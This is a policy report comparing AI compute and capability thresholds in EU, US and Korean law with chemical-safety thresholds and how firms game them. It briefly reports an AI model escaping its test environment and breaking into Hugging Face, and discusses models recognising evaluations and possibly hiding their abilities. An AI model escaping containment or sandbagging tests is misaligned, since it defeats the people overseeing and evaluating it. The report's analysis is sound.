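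A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. The Commission may therefore receive a notification for a model that does not exist yet. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep checking how much compute it actually uses.

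The developer can rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it bears the burden of proof and must support its case with test results or forecasts. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats these as a way to manage the risk, not as grounds for taking the model out of the tier. Similarly, good leak detectors do not exempt a plant with 2,500 pounds of chlorine from the RMP. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments, and end on the day the Commission tells it that they have been accepted. The developer must notify again if the facts change substantially.

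The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Act's criteria include the model's size, test results and number of users, so designation can take account of exposure. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

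According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Its July 2026 announcement on enforcement does not name any designated models.

CFATS also combined a numerical threshold with an official judgement, but its security duties began only after the judgement. Under the AI Act, the full duties apply from the start unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. Being just above the threshold therefore matters more for an AI developer than it did for a chemical site.

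The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's market access and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

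The Act is unclear about models that a company never releases. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet the Commission's guidelines say a model's lifecycle begins with the main pre-training run, and a notification can be due before that run ends. A commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), calls the exclusion a loophole. Its main example is an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was still testing the model, so it is debatable whether the Act's duties applied.

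### Compute and revenue in three American states

California, New York and Illinois avoid part of this problem because their laws cover a developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. California's definition includes anyone who has begun a training run and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Some duties still apply only at release, such as the report that must accompany each new model.

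All three states set the second trigger at $500 million in annual revenue. California counts the revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. A developer above both thresholds is a "large frontier developer" and has the heavier duties.

| Tier in the state laws | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; notify the state of critical safety incidents |
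| Large frontier developer | The same, plus more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York adds a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs; Illinois adds a yearly independent audit |

The revenue threshold is a poor measure of danger. If a company with $400 million in revenue and one with $600 million train identical models, only the second must publish a framework, although the models could do the same harm. Revenue does indicate whether a company can afford the work, and the tonnage bands in REACH partly indicate this too.

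The states' lower tier mainly requires reports, which is much less than the EU's upper tier requires. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency also suits a rough threshold, because the developer of a mediocre model that crosses the compute line only has to do some paperwork.

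### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 imposes safety duties on operators of AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree, which is 10^26 operations. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must also submit the results to the science ministry.

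South Korea's duties have no revenue threshold. The compute threshold is the same as in American law, but exceeding it is only one of the conditions for the duties to apply. The implementing rules also consider whether a system uses the most advanced technology and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and rights. This test of capability and impact is closer to the EU's, but a developer above the EU's compute threshold has to argue that the duties should not apply to it.

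### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act would keep the 10^26 threshold and replace the states' single revenue threshold with two combined tests of revenue and spending. Both tests cover the developer and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months. Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
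|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Any | Any | Publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | The same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; have a yearly independent audit; register with the Commerce Department; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
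| Very large frontier developer | The same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed outside body for continuous assessment |

The U.S. House bill defines development spending as money spent on the development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation of AI. The definition does not mention the cost of running finished models for customers, which can be very large for a popular chatbot. Accountants would have to separate the two, and a company that uses the same chips for both would need a rule for dividing their cost.

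The federal and state tests can classify the same company differently. A start-up that earns $200 million a year, has spent $4 billion on AI development in three years and trains a frontier model would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but too small for the states' heavier duties. An established software company with $20 billion in annual revenue and $600 million in AI spending over three years would become a large developer in California once it trained a frontier model, but would stay in the lowest tier under the federal bill.

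A developer has to meet both tests to reach a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $30 billion in three years but earned only $4 billion would remain in the middle tier, however capable its models were. It would not face continuous outside assessment until its revenue reached the threshold for the top tier. The bill applies the tests on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company could change tier mid-year, while California uses figures from the previous calendar year.

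The bill also has a trigger that depends on how a developer offers its model. A "substantial modification" includes releasing a model's weights or allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a new transparency report even if it had done no further training.

Violations of the transparency, audit and assessment duties would carry civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The penalty would rise to $10 million a day for a developer that disobeyed an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could issue such an order to any frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

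The FRONTIER Act remains a proposal. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in late August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September markup, when a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After the Hugging Face incident, he also wanted to add rules on containing models. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

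## How well compute tracks dangerous capability, and what direct testing adds

Researchers have disputed whether training compute is a good enough stand-in for dangerous capability since the first thresholds appeared.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024) makes a detailed case for compute thresholds. They argue that more compute predictably lowers a model's loss, that a model with lower loss tends to be more capable, and that a more capable model tends to pose greater risk. Each link has exceptions, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

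They favour compute anyway, largely because the figure is available early and outsiders can check it. A cloud company, for example, can confirm it without seeing the model or its data. Compute is also hard to fake, because a developer that trains with less of it generally gets a worse model. By contrast, a developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test while keeping the model's abilities almost intact.

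Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve only as an initial filter. They argue that because compute is a crude proxy, it should trigger light, provisional duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They compare this with EPA's ecological risk assessments, which begin by checking whether a contaminant's concentration has crossed a set level and go further only if it has.

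The best-known case against compute is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which calls the thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will emerge at which scale. At the time, Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer with a commercial interest in the rules. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the evidence for policymakers. Better data, better fine-tuning and new model designs can improve a model without more compute, and small models increasingly outperform large ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

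That example is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the formula in the previous section, Meta's model took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24, roughly five times as many. Still, Meta's model was better, and it came out only seven months after Falcon.

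Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure, but think that Hooker's essay misjudges what thresholds are for. The newsletter Transformer took their side in late 2024 in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. The article says that the obvious alternative, testing every new model for dangerous abilities, would require thousands of expensive evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk, and that many start-ups could not afford them.

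### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

Since 2024, researchers have tried to measure how much less training compute a given ability needs each year. One method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how quickly that compute fell. The other is to fit an equation that relates ability to compute and release date.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text-prediction tests. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* applied the slope method to a broader index of ability. Its headline figure of 60× per year is an average of the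 slopes, weighted by the author's judgement. The median slope was 16× per year.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho compares these and other estimates, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in training compute for a given ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Mainly a fitted equation | 3-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 64) |
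| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Fitted equation | 3-fold (95% interval 2 to 40) |
| MIRI | Slopes at several levels of ability | 16-fold (median) or 60-fold (weighted) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement of all the evidence | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |

The intervals are wide because developers rarely disclose their training compute and because benchmarks (standard tests) soon become too easy to separate the best models. The slope method can also give badly wrong results when there are few data points. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models alone would imply an improvement of more than 200 million-fold a year.

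Ho thinks that much of the improvement comes from better data, and that some of it requires training at large scale. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds for larger models, a group with few chips gains less each year than the headline rates suggest. But the experiment stopped at 10^18 operations, so it is weak evidence about models near the legal thresholds.

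Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. At Ho's best guess, a developer could reproduce it a year later with 10^25. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, this tenfold drop would take about two years. At the ends of Ho's interval, it would take seven months or a little over three years. All of these periods are short for a statute. The ability can also spread widely once developers publish model weights. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less.

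Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a new ability is still most likely to appear first in one of the largest training runs. There are exceptions, such as GPT-5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because the company focused on post-training, the later stages of training, on a smaller model.

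On this evidence, Heim and Koessler are right that compute helps identify the models where a new danger will probably emerge, and Hooker is right that a fixed number of operations does not correspond to a fixed level of danger. Hooker's point is a bigger problem for the FRONTIER Act, whose thresholds would have to track catastrophic risk, than for California's law, which aims to track the frontier.

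The price of using a model, which these figures don't measure, has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, measured on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Cheaper chips and more competition can both lower that price without changing the computation used in any training run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove these effects by looking at open models, which any company can host, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Its result still describes the computation needed to run a model, whereas a compute threshold counts the computation used to train it.

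### Reasoning and distillation

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, a type of model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps require computation every time somebody asks a question, and none of it counts as training compute.

Epoch AI's Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models did as well on some science and maths tests as non-reasoning models trained with about ten times the compute. On Epoch AI's combined benchmark index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since o1, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

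METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months. According to a forum post on its updated data, *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time for recent models is about three and a half months, or roughly a tenfold increase a year.

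It is hard to say how much of this comes from using more computation at answer time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out that developers began doing so within the same few months that they adopted written reasoning and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). One of its four measures, a set of unusual programming tasks with five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

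*Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) suggests that a system trained with only 10^24 operations might match a model trained with 10^26 if it reasons at length or tries each problem many times. Ansari offers this as an illustration and did not measure it. The gap would be ten times as large as the one Ho and Berg found, so for now it is best read as a warning. Reasoning has also weakened Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute, as GPT-5 shows. They gave that advice partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14%, in the cases they knew of for large models.

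Distillation weakens the link between compute and ability in another way. A developer has a large model produce answers, then trains a small model on them, so the small model picks up abilities that someone else has already used compute to develop. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Ho suspects that distillation also helped the Chinese company DeepSeek come close to o1 within months.

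The results for DistilBERT come from an old, narrow model, and there is no reason to think that every ability transfers equally well. Distillation also doesn't let a developer go beyond the best model available to copy. It makes compute a poor guide to who has an ability, but compute remains a much better guide to who will have it first. Whether the law counts the larger model's compute is a separate question.

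### A capability trigger, step by step

A law or company policy could skip the proxy and start a duty when a test shows a dangerous ability. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body for the leading developers, reports that capability thresholds are the most common kind in company frameworks. It regards capability as an indirect proxy for risk too, but a closer one than compute. A trigger of this kind takes five steps, shown here for hacking:

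1. Choose a harm and work out how a model could contribute to it. For example, a criminal with modest skills might use one to shut down a hospital's network.
2. Set the level of ability at which the model's help would matter. Summarising a textbook on network security changes little. Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software and writing working code to exploit it would change a lot.
3. Test for that level. Testers can use puzzles in which the model must break into a computer and retrieve a hidden string, real flaws from the past, or simulated networks that require a long series of steps.
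4. Allow for under-performance. Testers should give the model good tools, many attempts and plenty of computation, and may need to train it further for the task. They can also set the alarm below the level that worries them, because somebody may improve the model's performance after release.
5. Decide whether to release the model, add safeguards, limit who can use it or stop. The policy also needs an answer for an inconclusive test.

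The best-known company frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework had two levels for each kind of harm it tracked. A model reached "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then needed safeguards before release. It reached "Critical" if it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then needed safeguards during development too. The structure resembles Seveso's two tiers, except that OpenAI wrote the definitions and judged whether its own models met them.

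In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, after inconclusive testing. It had not established that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological or similar weapon, but it could not rule this out. A statute that required these safeguards only once that ability was proven would have allowed Anthropic to release the model without them.

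### The AI Act's criteria and a dual trigger

The EU's compute threshold only creates a presumption about a model's capabilities, so it is formally a shortcut to a capability test. The Commission can also designate models itself, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. These include the model's size, training data, test results, number of users, ability to learn new tasks, level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The annex sets no minimum test score.

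The Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts to help fill such gaps. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the Act's broader tier and proposes testing models in four areas, including comprehension and quantitative reasoning. It leaves the pass mark open and shows that how the four scores are combined affects which models qualify.

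Vanschoren (2025) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that a general capability test for the systemic-risk tier can miss a model that has mediocre scores but readily helps with a cyberattack. Vanschoren proposes a dual trigger that would combine general capability tests with safety benchmarks, which test how a model behaves when someone tries to get harmful output from it.

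To limit the cost, every general-purpose model would first take a fairly cheap set of tests, including some for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored highly or showed warning signs, and those intended for high-risk fields such as medicine, would then take more expensive tests for particular dangers. A group of experts would set the pass marks, and Vanschoren suggests revising the tests every six months.

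The proposal would catch some models that a compute threshold misses, but safety benchmarks often measure something other than hazard. One of Vanschoren's main examples, AILuminate, tests how well a model resists requests for dangerous or illegal material, and many models failed more than 10% of the time. A low failure rate can mean that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but refuses to share it. If the developer publishes the weights, somebody can train the refusals away. Regulators therefore have a sound reason to add duties when a model scores badly, but only a weak one to remove them when it scores well. The Commission already treats safeguards as a poor reason to remove duties when a developer tries to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

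The total cost of testing is another difficulty because many models would be tested. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will be above the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and Vanschoren's cheap tests would also cover the much larger number below it. Safety benchmarks are also unfinished. Vanschoren describes those for hacking as fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage.

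### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access to the model, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

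Outsiders disagreed about whether the evidence justified this. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports an improvement over earlier models, mainly in simulated attacks with many steps. Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate.

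In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. Epoch AI distinguished finding flaws in software from writing code to exploit them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks of exploit writing into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

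Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models as equal, for reasons that matter to anyone writing a capability threshold into law. Several benchmarks were too easy for both models to show a difference. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. In one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once.

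The evidence on finding flaws was less clear, since every available benchmark for it was too easy. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations. In April the count was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

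Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploiting software flaws was real and that wide release would probably have forced software companies to patch much faster. The advance in finding flaws may have been mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Anthropic's decision looks reasonable on this evidence, although some of the benchmarks that best showed the advance came out only after it was made.

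A compute threshold could have marked Mythos for closer attention. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that the model's abilities were in line with the trend, given its larger size, which supports using compute as a filter. But a regulator could not have learned from the amount of compute that the model's most worrying skill was hacking, or that partners could reduce the danger by repairing their software first. Testing revealed both facts, and they determined what Anthropic did.

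### How AI tests differ from toxicity tests

Test results arrive late because there must first be a model to test, and by then the developer's staff may be using it and thieves may want its weights. A single test during training is not enough either. A developer that relied on a test of the early version of Mythos would have underestimated the finished model. Because test results come late, Heim and Koessler argue that compute should come first, so that some security measures are in place before anyone knows what the model can do.

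The results also depend on how hard testers try. A failed attack may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time to reason. Under a capability trigger, a developer would save money by finding less, so Vanschoren wants rules against deliberate under-performance. A model that recognises a test could also, in principle, hide its abilities. METR's *Notes* describes a November 2026 experiment with 36 capability tests and 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake, but the experiment did not show that they hid their abilities.

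Tests can also overstate ability. In March 2026, METR reported that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular programming benchmark.

Much of the evidence comes from developers, but some comes from outside testers. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release, and the AI Security Institute tested Mythos. Outside testers need the developer's cooperation to get access to a model before its public release.

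Chemical testing differs from AI testing more in its rules than in the developer's involvement, since chemical companies also pay for most of the tests on their own products. For the 28-day toxicity study in REACH's second tonnage band, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes a protocol that normally requires at least three dose levels and an untreated control group, with at least five male and five female animals in each. The laboratory must follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on records and quality checks that government inspectors enforce. Regulators across the OECD then accept one another's data.

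Chemical law also sets fixed cutoffs for some test results. If a swallowed dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight or less kills half the test animals, EU law puts the substance in the most acutely toxic category, and Seveso's thresholds for that category apply. No AI law sets an equivalent cutoff score for hacking or help with weapons.

An AI model's score can rise when somebody finds a better way to use the model, whereas a pure substance has the same toxicity in every competent laboratory. AI tests can also become outdated quickly. Laboratories still use a revised version of the 28-day protocol that the OECD adopted in 1981, but Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges from 2024, was too easy by April 2026 to measure the best models.

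## How firms stay below chemical thresholds and how regulators respond

Any threshold gives a company just above it a reason to get below it. Suppose a European plant holds 12 tonnes of chlorine, two tonnes above the threshold for Seveso's lower tier. The manager could cut the stock, split it, move part of it elsewhere or not report it. All four would take the plant out of the official count, but they would affect people living nearby very differently.

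### Four ways to get below a threshold

The plant could cut its stock by ordering chlorine more often and never holding more than 9 tonnes. The largest possible leak would then be a quarter smaller. More frequent deliveries would offset some of this gain, because chlorine can escape whenever workers connect or disconnect a hose. The plant could also switch from chlorine to bleach, which would remove the gas from the site. The bleach manufacturer would still need chlorine, however.

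Splitting the stock lowers the risk only if the parts are far apart. If the company keeps 6 tonnes at each of two sites in different towns, no single accident can release more than 6 tonnes, although people in the second town are now exposed too. If the owner instead sets up a second company to run half the tanks on the original site, each company holds only 6 tonnes, but the neighbours are no safer.

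The plant could also leave some of its chlorine in a rail tank car on a siding outside the fence. Seveso doesn't apply to transport outside the sites it covers, or to temporary storage directly related to that transport. Another option is to replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one, which may or may not be safer.

Finally, the plant could keep all 12 tonnes and tell nobody, perhaps because the manager has never heard of the rule. The danger is then at least as great as before, and firefighters may not know what is in the tanks.

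Threshold gaming means deliberately staying below a threshold, lawfully or not, without an equal fall in risk. It can be hard to distinguish from a real improvement. The RMP covers ammonia dissolved in water only at concentrations of 20% or more, and suppliers sell a 19% solution to power stations, which use ammonia to clean their exhaust gases. A power station that switches from a 29% solution to a 19% one reduces its risk, because the weaker solution gives off less gas when it spills. But a 19% solution is barely safer than a 20% one, and the station needs more tanker deliveries to get the same amount of ammonia.

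### Missing releases in Massachusetts

The best measurement of how a threshold distorts reported data comes from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the toxic chemicals that American factories release. Congress created it in 1986, after the Bhopal gas leak. A factory with at least ten employees must report its releases of a listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds.

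The register records a factory's releases of a chemical only if the factory's use of it reaches a threshold. If a factory cuts its use of a solvent from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, it falls below the threshold and its releases disappear from the register, even if nearly as much solvent evaporates as before. Totals calculated from the register will then show the factory's releases of that solvent falling to zero.

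In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) estimated how much of the apparent progress in Massachusetts came from such disappearances. Massachusetts suited the study because it required factories to report their use of each chemical as well as their releases. It also asked any factory that stopped reporting a chemical to explain why, though factories didn't have to answer.

Between 1990 and 1999, 1,092 factories filed 23,200 reports on individual chemicals. In 3,758 cases, a factory reported a chemical one year and not the next. Factories gave a reason in about a third of these cases, and in two-thirds of those they said they still used the chemical but in an amount below the threshold. Bennear used the stated reasons to predict the missing ones, based on each factory's industry, the year, its releases and how far its use had been above the threshold.

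Nobody knows what the factories released after they stopped reporting, so Bennear calculated the trend under three assumptions.

| Assumed releases after a factory drops below the threshold | Fall in total releases, 1991–1999 | Fall in on-site releases, 1990–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, as users of the register normally assume | 53.9% | 75.7% |
| Decline at the average rate for factories that still report | 36.4% | 68.2% |
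| Stay at the last reported level for good | 30.9% | 43.1% |

Total releases include waste that a factory sends elsewhere for disposal or recycling. The top and bottom rows differ by 23 percentage points for total releases, which is the basis for Bennear's finding that up to 40% of the reported decline may be due to the thresholds. Bennear also sorted factories into four equal groups by their releases and found that up to 45% of the placements could be wrong because of the thresholds.

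The 40% figure is a worst case, since it assumes that a factory below the threshold never cuts its releases again. Some evidence suggests this assumption is plausible. In 287 cases, a factory dropped below the threshold and later went back above it, releasing on average 796 pounds more than in its last report before the drop. But factories that go back above the threshold may differ from those that stay below it.

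The result also depends on the starting year. Measured from 1990 instead of 1991, reported total releases fell by 36.7%, but under the most pessimistic assumption they fell by only 0.6%. Releases at the factories' own sites fell substantially under every assumption.

It is less clear whether the factories dropped below the threshold on purpose. Stavins and Miller (2004) call the responses strategic in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report to EPA on the project behind this research. Factories just above the threshold were more likely to drop below it than those far above. But a factory that uses 10,500 pounds can fall below 10,000 because of one slow year. The state recorded that a factory's use had fallen but didn't ask whether the threshold was the reason.

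Regulators have responded by lowering thresholds for the most worrying substances. EPA reduced the reporting threshold to 10 pounds for mercury and 100 pounds for lead. Massachusetts now sets a threshold of 1,000 pounds for "higher hazard" substances, according to Justia's *Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act* (2021). Factories can still drop below the new thresholds, but the amounts that go unreported are much smaller.

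### Clustering below air-pollution thresholds

If companies try to stay below a threshold, an unusual number of them should sit just under it, a pattern economists call bunching. Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, looked for it among American factories that emit air pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, a factory is normally a "major source" if it could emit at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year. The threshold is 25 tons in areas with extremely bad air and 10 tons in part of southern California. Major sources face tighter standards and must renew their permits more often.

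In data on about 46,000 facilities in nine states, facilities cluster just below all three thresholds. Ozaltun and colleagues conclude that many large firms shrink to avoid regulation. In the model they fitted to the data, hardly any factories choose potential emissions between 100 and about 124 tons, because the extra output isn't worth the extra duties. Regulators also focus more on major sources, for which an index of inspections, penalties and other enforcement was half a standard deviation higher.

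These results are good evidence that companies respond to thresholds, but weaker evidence that they game them. "Potential to emit" is an engineering estimate that depends on the permit. A factory can lower it by installing pollution controls or accepting a limit on its operating hours, and either can reduce actual pollution. The results come from slides, and the cost and benefit estimates were unfinished.

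*Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* finds similar clustering near the emissions threshold for California's carbon market. It estimates that ending the exemption for smaller emitters would raise productivity by 0.2%, because resources would move to more productive firms.

Both studies are about emissions, and their findings may not apply to stored chemicals, because the amount of chlorine at a site can change with each delivery, while an emissions permit can bind a factory for years. Ozaltun and colleagues list the Seveso directives among size-based environmental rules, which they describe as common but understudied.

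REACH gives companies a similar incentive, because its tonnage bands apply to each legal entity separately. A group that imports 120 tonnes of a substance through one subsidiary is in the band that requires a 90-day toxicity study. If two subsidiaries import 60 tonnes each, both are in the band below. The rules allow this, but they aren't evidence of how many companies have done it.

### Cold medicine and many small buyers

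The clearest measured case of splitting involves shoppers buying pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in common cold medicines. It is also the main ingredient in most of the methamphetamine that small American drug labs produce. States began restricting its sale in 2004. A federal law that took effect in 2006 limited each customer to 3.6 grams per day and 9 grams per month, and required shops to keep the medicine behind the counter and record each buyer.

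*Drug Control* (2013), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, tracks the results using police records of labs, dump sites and seized equipment. Police reported more than 24,000 such incidents in 2004 and about 7,000 in 2007. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, used the different dates of the state laws to separate the laws' effect from other trends, and estimated that the laws cut the number of labs in a state by 36%.

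The number of incidents then rose again, to more than 15,000 in 2010. Officials gave two reasons. Drug makers had found a method that needed only a plastic bottle and less pseudoephedrine, which led to more but smaller labs. They had also begun recruiting groups of people who each bought the legal maximum and pooled their purchases, a practice known as smurfing. A box that cost $7 or less in a pharmacy could sell for $30 to $100.

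Many states responded with electronic systems that link pharmacies and block a sale if the buyer has reached the limit. In 2011 the largest system covered 11 states and blocked just under 3% of attempted purchases. It caught individuals who bought too much, but it could not detect when separate buyers were working for the same person. Kentucky began tracking sales in June 2008, and incidents there rose from 442 that year to 1,758 in 2011.

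False identity documents weakened the limits further. Police in Tennessee found that a group of at least eight people had used more than 70 false identities to buy over 664 grams in nine months. The system blocked one of their purchases. But eight people with genuine documents could have bought 648 grams in that time without exceeding the monthly limit, so better identity checks alone would not have solved the problem.

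Blocking excessive purchases also made it harder for police in Indiana and Tennessee to identify suspects. The states' previous systems had recorded these purchases without stopping them, and officers could use the records to find suspects.

Oregon and Mississippi instead required a prescription, from July 2006 and July 2010 respectively. This largely replaced the purchase limit with a doctor's judgement of why the patient needed the medicine. The effect in Oregon is hard to measure because the rule began in the same year as the federal limits, and incidents had already fallen by nearly 63% from their peak. After adjusting for other factors, GAO still estimated that the rule was associated with a further fall of over 90%.

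Mississippi makes a better test because its legislature acted suddenly. *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs* (Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2014) compared the state with a weighted average of other places that had followed a similar path before the law. In the two years after the law passed, police in Mississippi seized 1,209 small labs, 65% fewer than the 3,500 in the comparison. When the researchers applied the same method to 48 other states and the District of Columbia, none showed as large an effect.

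Kentucky and Tennessee make up about three-quarters of the average used for comparison, and incidents were rising in both. In Arkansas and Louisiana, incidents fell by more than half between 2009 and 2011, although neither state had adopted a rule like Mississippi's by 2010. Federal money for cleaning up labs also ran out for much of 2011, which gave local police less reason to report them. The true effect may therefore be smaller than 65%, though it is unlikely to be zero.

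Some buyers crossed the state line. GAO counted more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states by people with Mississippi identification, although many of them may only have been treating colds. Arkansas and Alabama then tightened their rules for out-of-state buyers, and Alabama required a prescription from anyone whose home state required one.

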